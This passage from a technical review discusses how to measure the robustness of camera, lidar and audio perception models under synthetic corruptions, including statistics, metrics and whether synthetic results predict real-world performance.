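1. Average the error over all frames and random seeds of each sequence.
2. Draw 60 sequences at random, allowing repeats, and average their errors.
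3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

Kang and colleagues use this method but resample test questions instead of sequences. They first average over up to three random versions of each fault, and also report the accuracy for the worst version. Using several seeds is equally important on the rig. If all 60 sequences have the same dirt on the lens, the interval does not account for other patterns of dirt.

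To compare two models, the builder should compute the difference between their errors on each sequence, then resample those differences. Suppose each model's average error varies by 4 cm between sequences, but the difference between the models varies by only 1 cm. The interval for the difference is ±0.25 cm with this pairing and ±1.4 cm without it, so only the paired comparison could detect a difference of 0.5 cm.

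Thirteen faults at three levels give 39 comparisons. Even if two models are equally good, about two will look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Kang and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/39, the next below 0.05/38, and so on until one fails.

### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error compares a model with a fixed baseline, which for ImageNet-C is AlexNet. For each fault c, it divides the model's errors, summed over the severity levels s, by the baseline's:

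CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_base(c, s)

The final score is the average over all faults, and lower is better. This example for the rig uses illustrative values.

| Fault | Baseline's error at levels 1, 2, 3 | Candidate's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30, 40, 50 cm | 20, 30, 40 cm | 0.75 |
| Camera noise | 12, 15, 23 cm | 15, 20, 25 cm | 1.20 |

The candidate is 10 cm more accurate than the baseline in rain and only 3.3 cm less accurate in noise, but the average of 0.975 makes it look barely better. This is because the baseline handles noise well, so each centimetre of error there counts 2.4 times as much as in rain. A different baseline would change this weighting.

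*MultiCorrupt* applies the same idea to detection scores, where higher is better, with the BEVFusion model as the baseline. It also reports what share of its clean score each model keeps, and the two measures can rank models differently. In the dark, SparseFusion keeps 96.3 per cent of its clean score and BEVFusion keeps 96.9 per cent, but SparseFusion still scores 1.8 per cent higher because its clean score was higher.

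### Absolute and relative robustness

Maharana and colleagues use two measures, with accuracy A in per cent:

absolute robustness = 1 − (A_clean − A_corrupted) / 100

relative robustness = A_corrupted / A_clean

The table shows their results for VGGSound at the highest severity level, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
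|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8 | 27.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| EquiAV | 61.9 | 33.8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 | 11.1 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| ImageBind | 28.2 | 10.3 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 | 5.0 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Wav2CLIP loses 19.3 points and CAV-MAE loses 30.0, which gives them absolute robustness scores of 0.81 and 0.70. Wav2CLIP scores higher even though it recognises only 5 per cent of the corrupted clips, compared with 36 per cent for CAV-MAE, because its accuracy was already low before corruption. If it got every corrupted clip wrong, its absolute robustness would still be 0.76.

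Relative robustness reverses the order, with 5.0 / 24.3 = 0.21 for Wav2CLIP and 35.5 / 65.5 = 0.54 for CAV-MAE. It can also mislead when used alone, because a program that guessed at random among the 309 classes would do equally badly on clean and corrupted clips and get a perfect 1 on both measures.

A less extreme case is more likely to mislead a buyer. Maharana and colleagues call EquiAV a preferred choice for its higher robustness scores. On VGGSound, however, CAV-MAE is more accurate on both clean and corrupted clips, so a buyer has no reason to choose EquiAV for that task. The recommendation holds for Kinetics-Sounds, where EquiAV recognises 63.7 per cent of the corrupted clips and CAV-MAE 58.2 per cent.

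The same problem affects the *MSC-Bench* results for models that draw road maps from camera and lidar data. Of the four models, HIMap has the highest clean score, 74.3, but the lowest average relative robustness, 50.3 per cent. MapTR has the lowest clean score, 62.5, and the highest robustness, 55.9 per cent. Multiplying each model's clean score by its robustness gives its average score under corruption, which is 37.4 for HIMap and 34.9 for MapTR, so HIMap still performs better on corrupted data despite its lower relative robustness.

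### Worst-case score and distance from the clean prediction

The worst-case score is the lowest score over all faults and levels:

A_worst = min over c, s of A(c, s)

The worst-case score reveals a severe failure that an average would hide, but it depends heavily on the most extreme setting in the benchmark. It is also biased downward, because the lowest of 39 uncertain scores is low partly by chance. To correct for this, the builder can find the worst fault on half of the sequences and report the score for that fault on the other half.

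The distance from the clean prediction compares the model with itself:

D = average of ‖f(x) − f(c(x))‖

In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues measure how far a model's predictions shift when its input is corrupted. This needs no labels, so it also works on recordings without motion capture. For a position tracker, the shift limits how much the error can change. If the clean error averages 10 cm and the predictions shift by an average of 6 cm, the corrupted error averages between 4 and 16 cm. A small shift doesn't mean that the tracker is accurate, since one that always predicts the same position would have a shift of zero.

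It is best to report the clean and corrupted errors in centimetres first, and add the ratios and distances afterwards.

### Faults in both sound and picture

AVROBUSTBENCH, by Maharana and colleagues, applies 15 paired corruptions at five levels to the test clips of four datasets. Five pairs are digital: Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise, and compression. Six are environmental: snow, frost, spatter, wind, rain and underwater. The other four imitate human activity: a concert, smoke with sirens, a crowd, and interference, which rotates the picture and silences parts of the sound. The "rough, gritty" sound paired with frost seems unlikely to occur at a real site.

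Accuracy drops on all four datasets at the highest level. The table gives the best corrupted score for each.

| Dataset | Test recordings | Model | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet, everyday sounds | 16,742 | CAV-MAE | 49.9 | 32.0 |
| VGGSound, everyday sounds | 14,046 | CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, actions | 3,111 | EquiAV | 86.0 | 63.7 |
| Epic-Kitchens, verbs | 205 | TIM | 77.1 | 66.6 |

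The AudioSet figures are mean average precision, which depends on how a model ranks the possible labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies in the other rows. On Epic-Kitchens, TIM's accuracy fell more on nouns, from 67.3 to 49.4 per cent. Perhaps the model can still recognise an action from its movement when it can't recognise the object.

The drop in accuracy varies widely between faults. On VGGSound, CAV-MAE recognised 54.9 per cent of the clips with interference but only 17.3 per cent of those with compression. Digital faults generally reduced accuracy the most. The models also did badly on some compressed clips that people could still see and hear clearly.

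Tests with one corrupted modality show how much the pairing matters for CAV-MAE.

| Dataset | Clean | Video corrupted | Sound corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 65.5 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 35.5 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 58.2 |

On VGGSound, the losses from corrupting each modality alone add up to 24.5 points, but the loss from corrupting both is 30.0. On Kinetics-Sounds, the separate losses add up to 19.7 points and the joint loss is 29.9. Each modality partly compensates for faults in the other, which it can't do when both are corrupted. A benchmark that corrupted only one modality at a time would have underestimated the joint loss on Kinetics-Sounds by about a third.

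*MSC-Bench* found something similar in driving. It applies ten basic faults and six pairs of camera and lidar faults, each at three levels of severity, to the validation recordings of nuScenes. Losing either cameras or part of the lidar's echoes did the object detectors little harm, but losing both substantially reduced their performance.

But more damage doesn't always mean a lower score. Kang and colleagues tested 14 models on 273 questions about text, images or video, and sound, using 14 kinds of fault at levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70. At level 70, the most harmful single-modality faults were missing words, shuffled words, visual noise and missing sound. Visual noise lowered the scores of the six commercial models by an average of 11.6 points and those of the eight open models by 11.3, although the commercial models scored higher on clean inputs.

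In tests that combined heavy visual noise with missing words, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Models may still rely on text that looks mostly intact, and change how they use the image once the text is obviously broken, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. It does show that counting the damaged modalities, or adding up their severity levels, is a poor way to predict how much performance drops.

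Scores rose under some of the faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 per cent on clean questions and 85.1 per cent with low-resolution images. With 273 questions, the 95 per cent interval around such a score is about ±4 points, so a gain of 0.9 points is no evidence of improvement.

Removing clips that annotators could no longer interpret can also create false gains, because the remaining clips are probably easier. After this filtering, 96 per cent of the sound and image variants remained at level 10, but only 64 per cent at level 70. Builders who filter this way should recalculate the clean score on the clips that remain at each level.

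### Adapting to the corruption during the test

Test-time adaptation updates some of a model's parameters using unlabeled test data as it arrives. Many methods do this by increasing the confidence of the model's predictions. This can work if most predictions are right, but under heavy corruption it can increase confidence in wrong answers.

Maharana and colleagues applied seven methods to CAV-MAE at the highest severity level.

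| Method | VGGSound | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5 | 58.2 |
| TENT | 19.1 | 58.3 |
| RPL | 22.3 | 59.2 |
| SAR | 26.1 | 43.6 |
| SuMi | 35.6 | 60.9 |
| READ | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| EATA | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| AV2C | 44.1 | 62.3 |
| Clean clips, no adaptation | 65.5 | 88.1 |

AV2C, the paper's own method, gives more weight to predictions that are already fairly certain and adjusts how the model combines sound and picture. On VGGSound it recovers 8.5 of the 30 lost points, compared with 7.4 for the existing method EATA. On Kinetics-Sounds no method recovers more than 4.2 points.

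The averages hide large differences between faults. READ raised accuracy from 20.4 to 38.3 per cent on Gaussian noise but lowered it from 42.2 to 25.7 per cent on the underwater fault. READ was designed to rely on the cleaner modality, but there may not be a cleaner one when both are corrupted. In the Gaussian noise test, Maharana and colleagues observed that the model's attention shifted towards the picture as adaptation went on, so early mistakes affected later clips.

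Since each batch changes the model, clip order and batch size become part of the test. The builder should keep both the same for every method and reset the model before each new fault.

### When a bad sensor is worse than none

Kang and colleagues define a measure for the harm that a degraded modality does by being present:

M = A_missing − A_corrupted

If M is positive, the model would do better without that modality. *RobustA* provides the results needed for the same calculation in violence detection. The scores are average precision in per cent, averaged over eight sound faults or eight video faults, with every test clip corrupted.

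| Input | Baseline model | RobustA's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sound and video | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Corrupted sound, clean video | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| No sound, clean video | 69.1 | 72.6 |
| Corrupted video, clean sound | 65.6 | 72.4 |
| No video, clean sound | 49.5 | 67.2 |

For the baseline model, M is +3.2 points for sound, consistent with the earlier microphone results. For video it is −16.1, so corrupted video is much better than none, probably because video carries most of the information in this task. RobustA's own model estimates how unusual each input is and reduces its weight accordingly. It is more accurate than the baseline in every row, but it would also do better without the corrupted sound.

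Adding a corrupted modality can do more harm when the other modality is also damaged. With bit errors in the video and no sound, the baseline scored 59.2. Adding sound with high-frequency channel noise lowered the score to 45.5.

Similar failures occur with cameras and lidar. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with published results on nuScenes-C. The scores are mean average precision in per cent.

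| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar only) | BEVFormer (cameras only) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.3 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise in the images | Unaffected | 15.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | 20.8 | Unaffected | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Lidar data wrongly corrected for the car's motion | 11.0 | Unaffected | 9.0 | 27.6 |

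Fusion helps in the first three rows. Both fusion models beat the lidar-only model even with noisy images, and in fog, which affects both sensors, they beat both single-sensor models. In the last two rows, the fusion models score well below the camera-only model, whose input is undamaged, because they rely so heavily on lidar that good images can't compensate. With wrong motion correction, TransFusion scores below even the lidar-only model.

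These are separately trained models with different designs, so the comparison doesn't prove that fusion itself causes the failures. The failures are also avoidable. Narayanan and colleagues trained their detector with sensors randomly switched off and had it learn to correct misalignment, and it scored 46.0 and 51.0 in the last two rows. Its design had other advantages too, and the published results come from an earlier paper.

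Two kinds of baseline separate the possible causes of a large error on the rig: the fusion model with the camera off, and a model trained without cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that the fusion model has an error of 10 cm on clean data, 24 cm with a noisy camera and 18 cm with the camera off, while the model trained without cameras has an error of 14 cm. Switching off the noisy camera would remove 6 cm of error. Training the fusion model with missing cameras might remove another 4 cm. The last 4 cm above the clean-data error are roughly the effect of having no usable images.

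### How an average hides a severe failure

*MultiCorrupt* tests five camera-lidar detectors on ten faults at three levels. It uses the nuScenes detection score, which combines precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The table gives the share of this score that each detector kept.

| Detector | Clean score | Average share kept | Lowest share for one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
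| CMT | 72.9 | 0.865 | 0.786 (fewer lidar beams) |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 0.834 | 0.689 (fewer lidar beams) |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 0.830 | 0.676 (fewer lidar beams) |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 0.824 | 0.633 (fewer lidar beams) |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 0.795 | 0.583 (fog) |

In fog, DeepInteraction keeps 58 per cent of its score and TransFusion keeps 75 per cent. That result would rule DeepInteraction out for a foggy site, but it is hard to see in the average, which also includes nine moderate results. DeepInteraction's average is only 3 points below TransFusion's, and would be 0.819 without fog.

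The value for fog is itself an average over three levels. A share of 0.583 could come from 0.80, 0.70 and 0.25 or from three nearly equal values, and an engineer would interpret these results very differently. *MSC-Bench* reports that the performance of the detectors it tested was stable at the first two fog levels (300 and 150 m visibility) but dropped sharply at 50 m.

The choice of faults affects the ranking too. *MultiCorrupt* and *MSC-Bench* share five faults, with the same settings, and five detectors. *MSC-Bench* also tests Is-Fusion, which has the best clean score, 74.0, but keeps only 62 per cent of it on average, compared with 67 per cent for CMT. Of the five shared detectors, DeepInteraction ranks last in *MultiCorrupt* and BEVFusion third. In *MSC-Bench*, BEVFusion is last, keeping 55 per cent to DeepInteraction's 59. Six of the 16 faults in *MSC-Bench* are camera-lidar pairs,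 so its average gives joint failures far more weight than *MultiCorrupt* does.

CMT's lead in both benchmarks is decent evidence that it is robust, but weaker evidence of why. *MultiCorrupt* attributes the lead to how CMT handles each modality and to its training with missing modalities. But CMT also uses a different image network and larger images, 1600 × 640 pixels compared with 704 × 256 for BEVFusion. Testing the explanation would require training the same detector with and without missing modalities.

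For the rig, the main result should be a table with one row per fault and one column per level, showing each model's error and its confidence interval. A single average can follow, with its weights stated. Before the test, the builder should set a limit, for example that the vehicle must be within 20 cm of its estimated position in 80 per cent of frames, and then mark every cell that fails it. Each cell is still an average over time, so a tracker that loses the vehicle for a few seconds can have the same error as one that is always slightly off.

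## Whether the results hold in real conditions

A model that outperforms another in synthetic rain may not do so in real rain, and may even do worse. Proxy validity is the degree to which a conclusion drawn from synthetic corruption also holds under the real condition. It depends on the conclusion as well as on the corrupted recordings. The same recordings may be good enough for choosing between two trackers but not for estimating how often the chosen tracker will fail.

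### Four claims about realism

Someone who calls a synthetic corruption realistic may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Example for the courtyard | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The signal looks real | Synthetic dusk images have the same noise as real ones | Real recordings, with or without labels, and a comparison of their statistics |
| Models rank the same | The better tracker in synthetic rain is also better in real rain | Labelled real recordings, and several models tested on both kinds of data |
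| The same failures occur | Trackers lose the vehicle in the same places and for the same reasons | Labelled real recordings of comparable scenes, examined failure by failure |
| The error rate matches | The tracker fails in 5 per cent of frames in service | A representative sample of real operation, or real error rates for each condition and the frequency of each condition |

Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in photographs of crowds, compares its synthetic rain and snow with real weather images. It uses two image statistics for each kind of weather, and their values at every severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. The paper notes that this check doesn't test whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

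Image quality is also an unreliable guide to task results. In the simulated scenes of *SenseWeather*, adding depth and infrared data to image restoration improved detection and question answering in every paired comparison, even when standard image-similarity measures did not improve. Becker and colleagues likewise describe image quality and task robustness as linked but not interchangeable.

### Early evidence from photographs

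*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 kinds of image corruption. Others used unmodified images that differ from the original test set, such as ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original collection process; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and neighbouring video frames.

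A model that is more accurate on the standard test is usually more accurate on other images too. Taori and colleagues therefore measured only the accuracy beyond what this trend predicts, which they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard images and acc₂ is its accuracy on the other images. The function β gives the acc₂ to expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary models with 80 per cent accuracy on the standard images have 68 per cent accuracy on the other images. A model that scores 80 per cent on the standard images and 70 per cent on the others then has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

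One study found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most. On newly collected datasets, the best models trained this way gained about 1 to 2 points, and some gained nothing.

Results on the natural test sets are weaker evidence against sensor-corruption benchmarks than they may seem, because none of those sets isolates rain, darkness or a sensor fault. There is no obvious reason why a model's score on a blur test should predict how well it recognises a chair from an unusual angle.

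Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They trained networks on 40 corruptions, one at a time, and checked which other corruptions each network handled better as a result. They used these results to group the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and spatial transformations. They also assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random. For each benchmark, they correlated the accuracy losses of 21 models with the same models' losses on natural test sets.

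Six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.70 with ObjectNet. Taking one corruption from each of the six categories raised this to 0.76, and taking three from each, for a total of 18, raised it to 0.80. However, the balanced sets of 18 had a correlation of only 0.79 with ImageNetV2, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for two established benchmarks. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, the balanced sets had a higher correlation than the established benchmarks, at 0.71 compared with 0.57 and 0.44.

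These correlations use the plain loss of accuracy, without the trend correction, so they don't directly contradict the 2020 result. Laugros and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur. That comparison is more relevant to sensor benchmarks, since the synthetic and real faults have the same name and roughly the same cause.

### Segmentation in real snow, fog and darkness

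Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made this kind of comparison for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at severity level 3, then ran the same models on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They then correlated the two sets of scores across models.

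| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and even that researchers don't need to photograph the real conditions, but they acknowledge that fog and brightness are weak matches. The table fits that caveat better than the general conclusion. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between models that a straight line explains, is 75 per cent for snow, 58 per cent overall, 12 per cent for fog and 7 per cent for night. A team choosing a model for foggy roads would learn very little from the synthetic fog scores.

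The result for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker and noisier and adds artificial lights. The test used an unsuitable substitute for night, and a proper low-light simulation might do better.

More surprisingly, synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic frost and real fog may disturb the models in similar ways, as the researchers suggest, though some models are simply better than others at segmenting streets, and this alone would produce a positive correlation between almost any two tests. The published correlations don't correct for clean accuracy, as a measure of effective robustness would. Synthetic snow looked unlike real snow to a human observer but still had the highest correlation in the table.

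The correlations are imprecise because they rest on few models. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and image backbone for Cityscapes. With 26 independent models, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the models are closely related.

Another problem is that the researchers tested only severity level 3, which they chose because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. If synthetic fog at level 3 is much denser or thinner than the fog in ACDC, the weak correlation may come from the wrong strength rather than the wrong kind of corruption. ImageNet-C's fog also differs in kind from real fog, because it does not vary with distance. Running all five levels, which the paper mentions as a possible extension, would help separate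 these explanations.

ACDC includes rain, but the 15 corruptions don't, so rain counts only toward the overall figure. Cityscapes and ACDC also have images of different streets taken with different cameras, and part of each model's performance drop on ACDC may come from those differences.

Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would not show how often models fail in real conditions. If three models score 60, 50 and 40 per cent on synthetic snow and 30, 25 and 20 per cent on real snow, the correlation is 1, but each model's real score is half its synthetic score.

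A larger benchmark from the same university, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), repeats the proxy claim for segmentation. It also tests 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions, so it doesn't extend the claim to detection.

### Two SLAM programs that change places

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) asked whether a synthetic test leads to the same choice of program as a test in the real condition. They tested three SLAM programs that use video from a single camera. ORB-SLAM2 tracks hand-designed image features, while DPVO and DROID-SLAM match parts of the images with trained networks. They made 115 corrupted versions of one KITTI driving sequence: 65 with simple image corruptions, 35 with corruptions in the style of *3D Common Corruptions*, and 15 with two effects combined.

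Some runs were missing from the archive, so the comparison of the two trained programs covers fewer settings.

| Kind of corruption | Settings in which DROID-SLAM had the smaller error |
|---|---|
| Simple image corruptions | 13 of 43 |
| Depth-based and other physical effects | 33 of 33 |
| Two effects combined | 14 of 15 |

A team would choose DPVO if it tested only on the simple corruptions, but DROID-SLAM if it tested on the physical ones. Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to the physical fidelity of the corruptions. That is plausible, but the groups also contain different faults. The simple group includes JPEG compression and pixelation, while the physical group includes rain, low light and a camera flash. Some of the corrupted sequences also contain fewer frames than the original, which could affect the two programs differently. A cleaner test would compare uniform and depth-based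 versions of one fault, such as defocus, at similar strength and on the same frames.

To find out which choice was right, the researchers used four real sequences from 4Seasons, a driving dataset recorded in different weather and light. One sequence, recorded on a cloudy afternoon, served as the reference. The table shows the difference in average path error for the other three, with the synthetic results averaged over five severity levels.

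| Real sequence | Synthetic counterpart | Better program, synthetic | Better program, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The two programs ranked in the same order in real rain and winter conditions as in the synthetic tests, but the order reversed in the evening. With only two programs, guessing would get the order right in at least two of three conditions half the time, so this is modest evidence that the synthetic rankings carry over to real conditions. The margin between the programs was similar in synthetic and real rain, but this is probably a coincidence, since the routes and cameras differ.

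The evening result is better evidence that synthetic corruptions can mislead than of why they do. If the combined corruption uses the standard brightness function, it lightens the image and so represents evening poorly. However, DROID-SLAM also had the smaller error at every available level of the physical low-light corruption, so using that version would have led to the same wrong choice. The simple brightness and contrast corruptions, applied separately, favoured DPVO at every level tested, which matched the real evening result, though perhaps only by luck. Greater physical detail therefore didn't guarantee a better prediction.

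The study also used one route for all the synthetic tests and ran each condition once, so it can't show how much the results vary between scenes or repeated runs. The route clearly matters, because DPVO was much better on one clean KITTI sequence and DROID-SLAM on another. The real sequences are not paired recordings of the same drive, so differences between the roads may explain part of each margin.

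### Tracking loss and silent drift

The three programs also failed in different ways. ORB-SLAM2 stops producing a path when it can't find enough recognisable features. It returned no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with simple corruptions, 8 of 23 with physical ones and 5 of 15 with combinations. It failed at every recorded level of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow. All three programs had returned a path for each of the 11 clean sequences.

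DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but under the physical and combined corruptions it was often wrong by more than 100 m. Their networks give unclear matches less weight and continue, so small errors can add up over a long drive. DPVO optimises only a short stretch of the path at a time and can't correct itself when it returns to a place it has already seen. DROID-SLAM can, but if a corruption biases matches across the whole image, the result may be a smooth, consistent path in the wrong location.

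A vehicle can easily detect an explicit loss of tracking and switch to another sensor or stop, but silent drift triggers no warning. Both trained programs calculate a confidence weight for each match, but these weights are not calibrated probabilities that the path is correct.

Average error doesn't show whether a tracker fails with or without warning. Suppose one courtyard tracker reports no position in 10 per cent of frames and has an average error of 12 cm in the rest. Another always reports a position and averages 11 cm, but is wrong by more than a metre in 4 per cent of frames (illustrative values). The first may be safer, despite its higher average error, if the vehicle stops whenever it has no position. The builder should report the share of frames with a position, the error in those frames, and the share of frames with a large error and no warning. The comparison with 4Seasons covers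 only the ranking of DPVO and DROID-SLAM, so it doesn't show whether synthetic corruption predicts these kinds of failure.

### Real noise in driving video

For RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues checked whether robustness to synthetic noise carried over to real video. They estimated the noise in KITTI's frames and selected the noisiest 10 per cent. For each model, they took the difference in error between these frames and the others, and divided it by the model's clean error. They couldn't measure how far noise had shifted a model's predictions, because the noisy frames have no clean versions. By this relative measure, optical flow models that were robust on RobustSpring were generally robust on KITTI too. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because it had been trained on KITTI and had memorised some of it.

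Dividing by clean error affects what the check confirms. On RobustSpring, the four kinds of noise shifted SEA-RAFT's predictions by an average of 1.6 pixels and RAFT's by 6.8. Their clean errors are 0.36 and 1.48 pixels, so both have a ratio of about 4.6. By this measure the two models are equally robust, even though RAFT's predictions shifted about four times as far. Agreement between such ratios therefore doesn't confirm how the models rank by shift in pixels.

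Noisy frames may differ from the others in ways besides noise, such as being darker or containing foliage, whose fine texture an automatic estimate can mistake for noise. The check also leaves out rain and snow, the two corruptions that disturbed the models most. It supports using RobustSpring to compare relative robustness to noise, but it provides little evidence about the other 16 corruptions.

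### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Even if every synthetic result matched its real counterpart, the builder would still need to know how often each condition occurs. The expected failure rate at a site is

F = Σ w(c) · F(c)

where F(c) is the failure rate in condition c and w(c) is the share of operating time spent in that condition. The shares add up to 1.

In this illustrative case, a failure is a frame in which the tracker misses the vehicle's position by more than 20 cm.

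| Condition | Model A fails | Model B fails | Share of time, rainy site | Share of time, dark site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 2% | 2% | 55% | 45% |
| Rain, daylight | 10% | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Dry, night | 25% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Expected failure rate at the rainy site** | **7.1%** | **9.1%** | | |
| **Expected failure rate at the dark site** | **13.9%** | **6.9%** | | |

Model A is better at the rainy site, and model B fails half as often as A at the dark one. The failure rates in the first three rows are the same for both sites. A plain average of those rows gives 12.3 per cent for A and 10.7 per cent for B, which would lead to the wrong choice of model at the rainy site. In this example, A is better wherever rain takes up more than 1.5 times as much operating time as night.

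A plain average over a benchmark's faults gives each one the same weight, as if all were equally common. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses such an average and acknowledges that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. For a particular site, however, the builder can measure how often many of them occur with a light meter, a rain gauge and network logs. These measurements should cover only the hours when the system runs.

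Each severity level also needs its own frequency, because heavy rain affects perception more than drizzle does. These frequencies are easier to estimate if the levels are defined in physical units. Conditions that occur together, such as rain and darkness, need their own rows in the table, because adding the performance losses measured for each condition separately can give the wrong result.

Errors in the synthetic failure rates can lead to the wrong choice of model, even when the rates are weighted by how often each condition occurs at a site. If model A fails in 20 per cent of rainy frames instead of the 10 per cent found in the synthetic test, its expected failure rate at the rainy site rises to 10.6 per cent, and model B becomes the better choice.

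### Validating the courtyard benchmark

A small set of real recordings can test the conclusions that matter most. The numbers in this procedure are illustrative.

1. **Match the noise.** At dusk, with nothing moving, record the courtyard for a minute and compare the result with a synthetic dusk version of a daylight recording. At equal brightness, the two should have similar noise variance, similar correlation between neighbouring pixels and similar changes over time. The empty courtyard in real rain provides the equivalent check for false depth points and for the loudness and frequency content of the sound. If these statistics are far off, the simulation needs calibration before any model runs.

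2. **Record a small real set.** Drive the vehicle along 24 one-minute routes in dry daylight, then repeat the same routes at dusk and again in rain. Log the light level and rainfall. Motion capture may itself suffer in rain, so check it against a few surveyed positions. Then corrupt the daylight recordings using the logged values. Wet ground and other effects missing from the simulation should remain as differences, because the comparison has to reveal whether they matter.

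3. **Compare the rankings.** Run both candidate models on the real and the synthetic versions and calculate the difference between their errors, with a confidence interval based on whole sequences. If the difference varies by 2 cm between sequences, 24 sequences give an interval of about ±0.8 cm. That is enough to confirm a difference of 2 cm but not one of 0.5 cm. Adding other models gives a better test of the benchmark as a whole, though with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The builder should also compare the losses after allowing for clean accuracy, so that generally good models don't create the agreement by themselves.

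4. **Compare the failures.** Mark every moment at which a model reports no position or a badly wrong one, and note where the vehicle was and which sensors were affected. Suppose the synthetic failures lie in 20 per cent of the courtyard. If 15 of 30 real failures fall in the same area, that is well above the 6 expected by chance, assuming that the vehicle visits all areas equally. The other 15 need a closer look. Failures near a lamp, for example, might point to glare that the simulation leaves out.

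5. **Keep some recordings back.** If the comparison leads to changes in the simulation, the builder should make them using half of the routes and repeat the comparison on the other half. Otherwise the simulation may match only the recordings that shaped it.

This procedure can help choose between models, but 24 routes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even a tracker that completes all of them without a failure could still fail on as many as about 12 per cent of such routes. The builder also recorded the routes in one particular dusk and one particular shower, so the results may not hold in others.

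### Depth sensors, microphones and several nodes

The comparisons by Agnihotri and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues, and Oei and colleagues cover only camera images. They do not test whether synthetic faults in depth sensors or microphones, or faults shared between nodes, lead to the right choice of model. A close match between synthetic and real camera noise is not evidence that a synthetic microphone fault matches the effect of rain.

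The lidar results of Kilic and colleagues show how little we can learn from a few detector rankings about whether simulated rain matches real rain. In real rain, the detector Part-A² scored highest, followed by PV-RCNN and SECOND. The adapted fog model and the rain model by Goodin and colleagues reproduced that order, while LISA, which models the physics in more detail, swapped the first two. But the order was also the same on clear scans, so a team could have predicted it without simulating rain. Depth cameras need a separate comparison in real rain, which wets the ground and the sensor windows as well as filling the air with drops.

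For microphones, the builder can compare a recording of a vehicle in a shower with a dry recording mixed with rain noise recorded by the same array. The two can differ because wet tyres and splashes change the vehicle's own noise. If trackers fail differently on the two recordings, the added rain is missing something they depend on.

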